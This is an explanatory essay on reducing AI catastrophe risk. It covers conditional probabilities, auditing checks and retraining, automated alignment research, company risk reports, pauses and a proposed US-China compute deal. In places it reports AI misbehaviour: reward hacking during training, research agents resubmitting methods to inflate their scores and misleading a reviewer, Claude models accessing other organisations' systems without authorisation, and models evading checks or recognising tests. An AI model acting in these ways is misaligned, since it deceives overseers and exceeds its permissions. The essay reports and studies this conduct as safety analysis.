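Two people in the discussion also gave estimates that answered different questions. Christiano at first compared his own 50% with another participant's 95%. The participant then explained that the 95% assumed that whatever policies people tried would prove inadequate. Policies are most likely to be inadequate when the problem is hard, so the 95% applies to the worst cases and would be high even if policy usually worked.

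### Conditional probabilities and causal effects

A conditional probability is how likely you should think an outcome is if you learn that something has happened. The effect of an intervention is the difference it makes when somebody carries it out. An intervention can reduce the risk even when learning that it happened should raise your estimate of the risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that alignment is equally likely to be hard or easy, and that governments are more likely to require strict safety testing if alignment is hard, because they see more alarming incidents.

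| | Alignment is hard | Alignment is easy |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that governments require testing | 80% | 20% |
| Risk of catastrophe with testing | 30% | 2% |
| Risk of catastrophe without testing | 40% | 4% |

Testing lowers the risk in both columns. But if you learn that governments have required it, alignment is probably hard, and the risk is 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 2%, or 24%. If you learn that they haven't, the risk is 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 4%, or 11%. Someone who compared these two figures would conclude that testing more than doubles the risk.

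The causal effect of testing can be estimated by changing only the testing and keeping the chances of hard and easy alignment at 50% each. The risk is then 16% if governments always require testing and 22% if they never do, so testing lowers the risk by six percentage points. This is the same idea as the counterfactual imaging that Greaves recommends for defining a catastrophe. The bias can also make testing look more useful than it is, if the governments that require it are mostly careful ones whose other policies also make AI safer.

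The same caution applies to Wave 9 of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, in which the median expert's estimate of the risk by 2100 was eight points lower with slow progress than with rapid progress. A policy to slow AI might reduce the risk by a different amount, because the experts may have imagined progress slowing down for technical reasons, with no political conflict and no secret projects. A better question would specify who slows AI down and how, and have forecasters assume that the decision isn't evidence about how dangerous AI is.

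In EleutherAI's model, the uncooperative share stays below 10% in 35% of all runs. It does so in 60% of the runs in which, when AI labour catches up with human labour, observed misbehaviour is no higher than it is today. Low observed misbehaviour is therefore good news, but a company that achieved it by looking less carefully would not reduce the risk.

### What remains after an intervention

A falling incident rate can also mislead if an intervention removes the least dangerous failures. Suppose an AI system has 80 faults that testers can find, each with a danger of 1, and 20 that they can't, each with a danger of 10. Fixing 75 of the findable faults cuts the number of faults by 75% but the total danger by only 27%, from 280 to 205. Most of the remaining faults are ones that testers can't find, so further tests will be an even poorer guide to the danger than before.

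Preventing one kind of catastrophe leaves more futures exposed to the others. *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* sets out 2023 estimates that put the risk of humanity irreversibly ruining its future at 46%, with takeover accounting for 22 percentage points. The other 24 points come from the 78% of futures without a takeover, where the risk from other causes is therefore 24 ÷ 78, or about 31%. If alignment research prevented every takeover, and the futures it saved faced this same risk from war, dictatorship and other causes, the total would fall to about 31%, a reduction of 15 points rather than 22.

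## How much could alignment research and more careful companies change?

In 2023 Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, offered a "playbook" for avoiding a catastrophe from misaligned AI. He preferred that word to "plan", which to him suggested that people were bound to fail unless they pulled off several unlikely things. He thought humanity had a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field of AI safety stopped growing, and he looked for measures that would each improve that chance.

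### Karnofsky's playbook

Karnofsky chose four measures and described what a small or a large success with each might achieve.

| Measure | Small success | Large success |
|---|---|---|
| Alignment research | Training rewards become accurate enough that the first human-level systems turn out safe | A cheap method also works on far more capable systems |
| Standards and monitoring | Companies have a reason to hold back models they can't show to be safe | Governments turn the standards into law and enforce them internationally |
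| Careful leading companies | They fund safety work and set practices that rivals copy | They gain a lead of several months and spend it on safety research |
| Information security | Even a state finds it slow and difficult to steal a powerful model | Developers can contain even a misaligned system significantly more capable than people |

He claimed that some success with any of these helps a little, even if people neglect the other three. This is only partly true, because the larger gains depend on each other. A lead of several months helps a company little if it has no promising research to use it for, or if it loses its model to thieves in the first week.

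Karnofsky expected the first standards to be voluntary and easy to game. Under such a standard, a company might promise not to release a model that could copy itself and survive without human help, unless it had strong evidence that the model was secure and aligned. Companies that refused to join would find it harder to attract staff and customers, and governments might later write the standard into law.

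The researcher Carl Shulman has pointed out that standards that don't bind every developer mostly just delay the danger. If the effective computing power behind AI grows fourfold every year, a developer with a sixteenth of the leaders' resources reaches the leaders' present level in two years, since 4 × 4 = 16. A standard that binds everyone except that developer therefore delays the danger by about two years.

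Anthropic adopted a standard of this kind later in 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause on its own if it couldn't show that its models were safe enough. In Karnofsky's sketch, the only penalty for abandoning the standard was having to disclose it.

### Catching misalignment and trying again

Alignment researchers need a way to proceed when nobody fully understands what training does to a model. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers*, from 2025, proposes setting up many imperfect checks and correcting the model whenever a check reveals a problem. It compares these checks to the barriers along the gutters in a child's first game of bowling, which guide the ball to some of the pins even though the child can't aim.

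Developers first train a model as well as they can. At several points they audit it in ways such as examining its internal workings and putting it in situations that might provoke bad behaviour. If they find a warning sign, they look for the rough cause, go back to an earlier stage of training, change something and try again. For instance, when Anthropic tested partly trained versions of Claude 3.7, it found reward hacking on programming tasks and partly fixed it by adjusting the training. Developers also keep monitoring the model after release.

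The proposal assumes that ordinary training can produce an aligned model, though not every time. It also assumes that at least one check would expose any model misaligned enough to cause irreversible harm. No single check is reliable enough, but Anthropic expects that about half a dozen good ones would catch any such model of roughly human ability.

The value of the checks depends on how often training produces an aligned model. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the checks catch 95% of misaligned models and never reject an aligned one, and that developers retrain until a model passes.

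| Chance that one attempt produces an aligned model | Average attempts until a model passes | Chance that the passing model is misaligned |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 0.05% |
| 50% | 2 | 5% |
| 5% | 10 | 49% |
| 1% | 17 | 83% |

If alignment is moderately difficult, the checks cut the chance of ending up with a misaligned model from 50% to 5%. If it is very difficult, most of the models that pass are misaligned ones that the checks missed. A developer who needed ten attempts should therefore trust the result much less than one who needed two, even though both models passed the same checks.

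The figures in the table also hold only if the checks stay equally good from one attempt to the next. Anthropic worries that they won't, because each round of retraining tends to select for models that can get past them. It thinks developers with a full set of excellent checks could plausibly repeat the process thousands of times without weakening them much, but even a handful of repeats could be too many for developers with only two or three checks.

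Developers can test their checks for misalignment by having a team build a misaligned model that tries to evade them. If the model gets past the checks, they need work. If the checks catch it, that is only mildly reassuring, because the team can try just a few of the ways a model might be misaligned.

Anthropic expects both assumptions to start failing once AI is much better than people at reasoning. It hopes that human-level systems will be doing much of the safety research by then.

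### AI agents as alignment researchers

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find training methods to reduce ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and reward hacking. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. The agents read earlier research, proposed methods and tried each one for about 30 minutes on a small open model. They could see each other's scores. A monitoring model first read their code and rejected it if it used test data or trained the small model on a stronger model's answers.

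The score measured how far a method moved the small model towards perfect behaviour:

share of gap closed = (score after − score before) ÷ (perfect score − score before)

A model that goes from 40% to 70% on an honesty test closes half the gap to 100%. Each failure had three to five tests, and Chen and colleagues combined the results with a geometric mean, so a method scored zero overall if there was even one test it didn't improve on.

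The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the gap, with the smallest improvement for sycophancy and the largest for reward hacking. They also improved behaviour on tests the agents had never seen, and worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly made the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

They also gave 28 experienced safety researchers up to eight hours each to propose ideas on seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. For deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the human ideas 20%, but this compares the agents' best methods with an average human idea. Against the best human idea, the agents' advantage was about 20%. The researchers also couldn't see how their ideas performed and improve them, while the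 agents could pick the best of about 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct contest. They suggest that people choose what to measure, agents search for methods, and people then refine the best ones.

Another experiment came closer to what the hope requires, because a weaker AI, Claude Sonnet 5, tried to align an early version of a stronger one, Claude Opus 4.8. Sonnet 5 closed 65% of the gap in about 60 hours, using some 2,400 training examples. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%. But Sonnet 5 was optimising the score on the same kind of automated audit that produced these figures, whereas Chen and colleagues kept that audit as an independent test in the main experiments. Nobody has yet tested whether the improvement survives further training on other tasks.

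All this work aimed to improve a score. Models seem to be poor at choosing which research is worth doing, where there is no such score. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, August 2026) tested this by having models choose between two safety research proposals in each of 92 pairs. The best model agreed with the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it.

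Random guessing on the 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 95% of attempts, so even the best model's result is hard to distinguish from guessing, and a score below chance may be bad luck. Still, the test gives no sign that better models are learning to judge research, even as they improve quickly at tasks with checkable answers.

Using AI agents to do alignment research could be dangerous even if no agent tries to sabotage it. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis and colleagues, 2026) considers a programme in which agents do the research and then estimate how safe the next generation of AI is. Some of the work will be hard to check, and people may miss the agents' mistakes. The final assessment could then convince a company that a badly misaligned system is safe.

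Deliberate cheating would make this worse. Chen and colleagues found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to get a higher score through random variation, but in eight the agent tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden step. None of the cheats became a reported result, but the agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, and agents that do might succeed.

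Another difficulty is that some failures take longer to appear. Five agents could test around 150 methods in two days because each test was short. If a failure appeared only after an AI had worked on its own for two days, they could test only five. Chen and colleagues expect that alignment may therefore improve more slowly than AI's abilities, where feedback is easier to get. Automated research could solve most of the known, measurable problems and still leave people further behind on the ones that matter most for preventing a takeover.

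### Low risk because of limited abilities

Outside reviewers have examined how much the existing safeguards contribute. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risks from its models. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on a security blog, the company had raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low".

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk from Anthropic's models as of July was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.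 Some examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and used only Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic also had the right to block publication or remove passages, but it removed nothing, and the reviewers didn't change their conclusions.

If an estimate of catastrophic risk is low because current models lack the ability to cause a catastrophe, it may not stay low as models improve. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, has goals that would lead it to do so, and gets past the safeguards. If we invent probabilities of 2%, 20% and 50% for these conditions, the risk is 0.2%. If better models raise the first probability to 60% and nothing else changes, the risk rises thirtyfold, to 6%. To keep it at 0.2%, alignment research and better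 safeguards would have to cut the combined probability of the other two conditions by a factor of 30.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) expresses more confidence in the models' limits than in the safeguards. It rates strong hidden abilities as "unlikely" and severe, pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed as "very unlikely". If such misalignment existed, Anthropic thinks its safeguards would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. The "very unlikely" rating rests on several weaker arguments, including those from experience with earlier models and from the results of alignment tests. Weak arguments can add up to a strong one unless a single cause could defeat them all. A model that recognises when people are testing it could undermine both arguments, and Anthropic lists that possibility among the report's limitations.

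METR raised similar doubts in other reviews. In May, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its claim that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that this risk was low for the July models but considered it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

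In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger wrote that he thought most current language models were pretty well aligned, but that he was still very worried about future ones. Good behaviour by today's models is weak evidence about how models will behave when they could succeed at things today's can't.

Incidents during testing give more direct evidence about monitoring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models were taking hacking tests that a partner had built. They had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet.

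Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three of the incidents in July. The search missed some transcripts, and the company found the fourth incident in August, seven months after it happened. A later search of 481 million transcripts found no others as serious. Companies can evidently check a large amount of AI activity after the fact, but a seven-month delay would be far too long for a system capable of irreversible harm.

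### Pauses, safety cases and auditors

OpenAI has tried to shorten that delay. According to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October after a research model gained limited internet access. It now trains its frontier models without live internet access and has its strongest models continually look for gaps in the containment. A central system can stop a training job's model output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

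The pause shows that a leading company will stop expensive work when it sees a warning sign, as the bumpers proposal requires. It lasted only 11 days, so it is weak evidence that OpenAI would stop for months while competitors carried on. If AI is used to test the containment, a misaligned model might find a gap and not report it.

OpenAI also introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. To make one, the company has to write down its assumptions, so others can challenge the weakest. OpenAI reviews a model before release and also before staff can use it, because a model used inside the company could do harm before the public sees it.

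In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can yet check such arguments properly. Researchers have no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to escape human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training made a model safer or just taught it to do well on the tests. Cotra thinks verification and auditing are valuable, but worries that people are planning them before agreeing on what evidence would count.

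In September 2026, President Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month after that, so the companies will choose their auditors before they know the standards.

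An audit reduces risk only if it changes what a company does. If auditors notice half of all dangerous models, and companies act on half of those warnings, the audits prevent a quarter of the dangerous releases. Better tests would help auditors notice more dangerous models, but getting companies to act on more of the warnings takes a law, public pressure or a willingness to lose money.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, from November, has more international support but commits its signatories to less. The Next Web reported that six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed it. They promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Shared alerts could still help, since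 a company that learns how a rival's model escaped its test environment can fix the same fault in its own systems.

### Plans that depend on many conditions

The researcher Michael Dickens objects that AI companies' plans need too many things to go right. He examined Google's safety plan from April 2025, which he considered the best of them, and listed eight conditions it relied on. He argues that the plan fails if any one of them does. Eight independent conditions, each 90% likely, have only a 43% chance of all being true.

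Dickens wants "breadth-first" plans, in which measures rely on different conditions, so that one can work when another fails. He accepts that Google's plan has some breadth, since it aims to give the model good goals and, separately, to limit the damage if that fails. One of the plan's eight conditions can also be met in several ways, because an AI used for alignment research might be aligned, be misaligned in a way that people can easily spot, or not need to be aligned at all.

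Karnofsky's view of the baseline risk suggests that a plan's failure wouldn't necessarily lead to catastrophe. If the plan has a 43% chance of working, and the risk is 30% when it doesn't, the total risk is 0.57 × 30%, or about 17%. The 57% chance of failure is alarming only if the risk without a working plan is close to 100%, as the most pessimistic researchers believe.

Dickens's advice is still sound for anyone deciding what to fund next. Anthropic's half a dozen checks all rely on the same two assumptions, that the AI is not far beyond human ability and that the company has time to retrain it. If either is wrong, another check of the same kind adds little protection. A halt to development doesn't depend on those assumptions, but a single company can't impose one on its rivals.

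### Careful companies in a race

Some critics think that careful companies make the danger worse. On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organisers object that Anthropic warns against AI that improves itself while racing to build it first. They also cite the company's decision in February to drop its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to The Next Web, the signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, and included the computer scientist Judea Pearl and the psychologist Steven Pinker. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week.

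Dario Amodei had answered similar criticism from the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin in October, in an exchange reproduced in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Amodei calls Anthropic's strategy a "race to the top", in which the company raises the standard for the whole industry by showing that it can build AI responsibly. He says this works far better if the company is at the frontier. As evidence of good faith, he lists costly decisions such as supporting California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, adding strong safeguards against biological weapons and delaying the release of its Mythos model.

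Calvin's list includes deals for $500 billion worth of computing power, heavy spending on using AI to speed up AI research, and a draft bill that would have overridden many state laws. It also includes a letter telling Congress that Claude's unauthorised hacking was best understood as the result of a configuration error, a claim Anthropic later walked back. Amodei replied that the spending was ordinary business, defended dropping the pause commitment as necessary for flexibility, and admitted that the company could have handled the letter and the bill better.

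Amodei's list is better evidence that Anthropic is sincere than that its strategy works. The strategy works only if rivals copy its precautions more than they speed up to match its models. Karnofsky, whose wife is Anthropic's president, argued in 2023 that a careful company would not have to speed up the race much, because it could avoid releasing anything more advanced than its rivals already had. Holding back in this way is hard to reconcile with Amodei's wish to stay at the frontier, or with Anthropic's remark after the White House Accord that "you can't do safety from second place".

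The more Anthropic speeds up AI development, the more its rivals would have to copy its caution for it to do more good than harm. Suppose again that the risk of catastrophe is 30% in a race and 10% with careful development, and that a race is 60% likely, which makes the overall risk 22%. If Anthropic's presence makes a race 75% likely, its example must bring the risk in a race below 26% to reduce the overall risk, because 0.75 × 26% + 0.25 × 10% is also 22%. If a race was already certain, any reduction would be a gain. Karnofsky leaned towards this second view, since most people building AI in 2023 didn't take the danger seriously and would have carried on without Anthropic. METR has estimated how fast Anthropic is moving, but nobody has made a comparable estimate of how much Anthropic has caused its rivals to speed up or become more careful.

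## Would slowing AI development improve the odds?

When one company slows down, its rivals can overtake it, so the more ambitious proposals would slow all the leading developers at once. Delay helps only if people get more safety work done before AI becomes dangerous than they would have at full speed. Alignment researchers could use the time to improve their methods, governments could pass laws and train inspectors, and engineers could build equipment that lets countries check on each other. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention "has time to keep up".

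A year of delay can help a lot or very little, depending on what happens during it. If the slowdown also denies safety researchers better AI systems, they lose help they were counting on. If companies spend the year improving their training methods and then apply the improvements all at once, progress jumps when the slowdown ends, and most of the time gained is lost.

### How much time there may be

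A slowdown is more valuable when there is less time left to prepare. If AI is one year from automating AI research, a two-year slowdown triples that time. If it is 14 years away, the same slowdown increases it by only a seventh.

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group that wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, now expects a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down a lot (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). Roughly, this means that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. The group also sees a 35% to 65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the forecasters, had given a superhuman AI researcher only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

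METR's October assessment of Anthropic did the most to change the forecasters' minds. They calculated from METR's central estimates that AI was speeding up Anthropic's progress by a factor of 1.7. Even the most aggressive version of their model had put the chance of such a large speed-up by November below 4%. When they kept only the runs that matched this speed-up, the median date for a superhuman researcher moved to February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. These methods support each other less than they seem to, because several rely on figures from Anthropic and METR's range for the speed-up was wide.

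The researcher Ege Erdil expects full automation later, and gave a median date of 2040 in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a debate that Dwarkesh Patel published on 27 November. But Erdil saw about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. Someone who accepts these estimates has less reason to stop development today, but still has good reason to make sure governments could stop it within two years.

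### A verified deal between the United States and China

The most detailed proposal for a slowdown is the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which Kokotajlo and five co-authors published in July 2026. It describes "Plan A", the future they recommend rather than the one they expect. In this scenario, the United States and China agree in 2029 not to race to superintelligence, which would otherwise have arrived in 2030. Under the deal, companies keep improving their models until the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. Companies then hold AI at that level while huge numbers of these systems work on alignment. Superintelligence follows in 2040, once people are very confident they can align it.

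Under the plan, the two governments would ban rapid intelligence explosions driven by automated AI research in order to buy time. They would also require companies to publish what happens in the data centres that train frontier models, including training methods and alignment techniques, but conversations with customers would stay private. Safety researchers could then learn from every company, and outsiders could more easily spot dangerous practices or hidden biases.

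A third aim is to spread AI widely, so that no company or country has an overwhelming lead. Kokotajlo thinks the time and openness would largely achieve this, because others would catch up. Finally, the authors want progress to be reversible. Computing power would keep growing during the deal, so if the deal broke down, the race might restart with 10 or even 100 times as much. They therefore want each side to be able to destroy the computing power its rival built after the deal began. The United States might build its new data centres in Mongolia and China might build its in Canada, where the other side could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war.

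*AI 2040* assumes that neither side trusts the other. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed some of the scenario's text, describes how they could still check compliance:

1. Inspectors control the supply of new chips. Only a few companies design advanced AI chips and only a few factories make them, all in the United States, China or countries that depend heavily on one of them.
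2. The two countries find the existing chips. Most are in data centres the size of small cities, and sales records help to trace the rest. The AI Futures Project estimates that this would find 98.5% of them.
3. Each country moves its chips to licensed data centres, where the other's auditors install monitoring devices and check that nobody has tampered with them.

The devices don't exist yet, but might be ready in one or two years. Kokotajlo's group expects the first ones to cost a few billion dollars in total, and later ones to add 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre. That is cheap compared with what companies already spend on computing power.

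The remaining 1.5% of chips could support a secret project. The AI Futures Project calculates that such a project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion and a decisive military advantage. That estimate depends heavily on how quickly training methods improve. If better methods cut the computing power needed to train a given model by two-thirds each year, then after just under four years a country's hidden 1.5% could train any model its whole stock could have trained at the start. The plan's openness would also help the secret project, which could copy every published improvement. A decade is a safe estimate only if progress in training methods slows sharply, or if an intelligence explosion takes far more computing power than a country has when the deal begins.

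### How much the deal might reduce the risk

The authors put the chance that governments adopt Plan A or something like it at 5% to 20%. Lawfare reports that Kokotajlo has since changed his estimate. He thinks there is about a 15% chance of total catastrophe even with the deal, which he compares to playing Russian roulette with everyone. He supports the plan because he thinks the alternatives are worse, and he considers loss of control more likely than not if the race continues.

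To see what these numbers imply, assume that the risk without a deal is 55%. If the deal has a 10% chance of happening, the total risk is

0.1 × 15% + 0.9 × 55% = 51%

If campaigners and diplomats raise the chance of a deal to 20%, the total is

0.2 × 15% + 0.8 × 55% = 47%

The campaign lowers the risk by four percentage points, even though the deal still probably won't happen. Someone who puts the risk without a deal at 25% would calculate a reduction of only one point. Both results also depend on the deal itself causing the fall in risk, but governments wise enough to sign one might have avoided catastrophe another way.

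The scenario now has a serious timing problem, because its deal begins in 2029 but most of the same authors expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. They have changed their advice accordingly. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, wants the United States to pause AI research as soon as possible, both to gain time and to show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume, but only as fast as needed to stay ahead. Kokotajlo likewise thinks the United States should regulate its own companies first, arguing that this would also slow China because Chinese developers build largely on American progress.

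China might have its own reasons to sign. It is behind, so an enforced tie would improve its position, and its leaders also have to worry about social disruption and losing control of AI. Kokotajlo thinks restraint should be easier to justify than it was with nuclear weapons, which are unlikely to turn on the country that owns them, but this argument will persuade only leaders who believe AI might do so.

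### Whether the deal would last

Arms control agreements often break down. *Introducing Plan A* points out that the START treaties between Washington and Moscow lasted a few decades, but Russia suspended its participation in the last one in 2023 and it expired in 2026. The nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

Eli Lifland, who co-wrote Plan A, estimates a 35% to 40% chance that a deal to slow or pause AI would collapse or become badly impaired within five years. If that risk stayed constant, the chance over ten years would be about 61%, with outright collapse making up about half of it, or 30%. If a collapse brought back the assumed 55% risk, collapse alone would add 17 points, more than the 15% Kokotajlo estimates for every kind of catastrophe under the plan. The two estimates are consistent only if the deal becomes more stable with age, or if the research done in the meantime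 makes a later race less dangerous. Lifland expects better AI to help stabilise the deal, for example by improving ways to detect cheating, but he isn't confident of this.

Critics worry that if the agreement collapsed, the world could be worse off than if nobody had signed it. Only a few companies today could plausibly build superintelligence soon, but dozens might be able to after years of shared research. Plan A proposes destroying the new data centres after a collapse, but governments can't destroy published knowledge. The reversibility principle would also have to work when the two sides trust each other least, and a government facing a sudden race might refuse to give up its computers or try to disable the kill switches.

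### Stopping instead of slowing

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) wants a halt to AI development. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), by MIRI researchers Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, compares a halt with three other ways governments could respond to advanced AI: light regulation, much as today; a US national project to win the race and control AI worldwide; and a standoff in which countries hold each other back by threatening sabotage. Barnett and Scher think all three alternatives carry an unacceptable risk of catastrophe.

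They prefer to build an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to restrict dangerous AI development everywhere, and later to use it for an internationally coordinated halt. Governments can start building the off switch before they agree that a halt is necessary. Locating chips and training inspectors might take years, and governments could begin that work even if they shared Erdil's expectations about timing.

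*AI 2040* includes a halt, "Plan S", among its alternatives. In the version its authors prefer, companies stop making AI more capable for at least three to five years, then resume much more slowly than under Plan A. Lifland thinks this would be far better than racing but not as good as Plan A, mainly because the deal might not last. If a deal collapsed after three years, people under Plan A would already have used better AI for a great deal of alignment research, while people under Plan S would have gained time but had much less help from AI.

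Supporters of a halt reply that a halt needs a simpler rule, that no one trains new AI until there is very strong agreement that it's a good idea. Under Plan A, officials would have to keep deciding whether each step is safe, under pressure from companies that want to continue, and nobody has shown that regulators can tell good safety cases from bad ones. Dozens of companies would also run AI as capable as top human experts for years, and one mistake at one company might be enough to cause a disaster. The halt's supporters cite human cloning as a technology the world has largely held back, although cloning never promised anything like the profits or military power of AI.

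They also doubt that expert-level AI would help as much as Plan A assumes. Current models do poorly on *TASTE*, the test of judging research proposals, which gives this doubt some support.

Much of this disagreement is about how capable governments are. Using AI for research during a deal to slow AI development is more valuable if the deal is likely to end soon. But officials who can't maintain a deal may also be unable to judge safety cases, which makes a simple ban look better.

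### Pauses triggered by dangerous capabilities

A conditional pause takes effect only when a specified condition is met, for example when tests show that a model could help build a biological weapon or automate AI research. The company then stops development until its safeguards match the danger. Companies may accept this more easily than an unconditional halt, because it barely affects them if the danger never appears.

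The approach depends on tests that detect the danger in time, which is hard if AI becomes too capable for the tests or recognises that it is being tested. A company also has an incentive to interpret ambiguous results in its own favour. OpenAI's September pause followed a security incident, which was much harder to explain away than a test score.

Lifland therefore prefers to cap the computing power that companies spend on AI research. Kokotajlo has suggested that they might have to use 80% of their computing power to serve customers, leaving 20% for research and development. An inspector could enforce this without deciding whether a model is safe, though companies might disguise research as customer use. A cap would also slow harmless research unless it exempted safety work, and those exemptions would give companies another way to cheat.

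### Pacing the frontier

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies have also asked for the means to slow down. Their open letter of 28 July 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*, asks the American government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter leaves open when to use these tools, so people with very different timelines could sign it.

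A September letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) asked AI companies to immediately negotiate a common framework for pacing development that third parties could verify, because government might be too slow. A common framework would help because no company wants to slow down alone. It would not bind a company that stayed out, and the letter says it should not replace government action.

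In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) outlines a more specific proposal for an American law. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators who work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. It would also let the government block training or releases that pose an unacceptable risk. To keep AI from building its own successors too quickly, companies would have to wait before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. The wait would start at perhaps 60 to 90 days, and an agency could make it much longer.

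*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, a LessWrong post by annawang (2026), proposes that developers wait for a set period before using a new version of a model for anything but safety testing. The developer would start the wait by sending an auditor a hash of the version, a short code that identifies its exact contents. The wait would be 10 days at first and might later rise to 90, partly because some problems appear only when AI systems work for a long time or in large groups. An auditor could make an exception in an emergency, such as when a company needed a repaired model to stop a harmful one. Developers could keep training the model during the wait, since a ban on training would encourage them to submit fewer versions for testing.

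Forecasters have estimated how much time these waits would gain. Lifland assumed the rule would begin in January 2027 and cover every small improvement to a model. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate the effect on superintelligence (ASI).

| Waiting period | Delay to a superhuman AI researcher | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work | Delay to superintelligence |
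|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | About 2 months (for 60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (for 60–90 days) | 126 days |

The wait delays superintelligence by more than its own length because the disadvantage of using an older model grows as AI progress speeds up. A 60-day-old model is only slightly behind when AI improves slowly, but may be far behind during an intelligence explosion. Companies would never have to stop their research, though. As Gould and Bostock explain, they would continue it with the best model that had already completed its wait.

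In his September essay, Amodei hoped that pacing would gain "an extra year or two". A 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about a third of a year. That is about 2.1 days for each day of waiting, compared with 2.6 under the 14-day rule. At the lower rate, a one-year delay would require waiting almost six months, or longer if the rate keeps falling. The agency's power to extend the wait could therefore matter more than the wait's initial length. These estimates of the delay all come from a single group's model, which had just failed to predict how much AI was already speeding up research.

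Anthropic has agreed to try a 14-day wait. It has also delayed a training run, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026). Lifland estimates that delaying a training run by six weeks while other research continues postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. Researchers would use the six weeks to improve their methods, so the later run would produce a better model and recover nearly all the lost time. Lifland suspects that the model behind his estimate slightly understates the postponement.

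Amodei rejects a full pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can make the risks very small if they choose well. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) objects that Amodei asserts this last point without arguing for it. Mowshowitz thinks that good safeguards and moderate caution deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but that this gives little assurance about superintelligence.

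Lifland has a more practical objection. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, and that America's lead over China is much shorter than that. If he's right, a domestic law can't deliver what Amodei promises without a deal with China. Amodei does want to coordinate with China on safety while keeping the limits on chip exports, but this is a minor part of his essay. If alignment needs only another year or two of careful work, Amodei's approach could be enough, and it would be much easier to get through Congress than Plan A.

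### The power needed to enforce a slowdown

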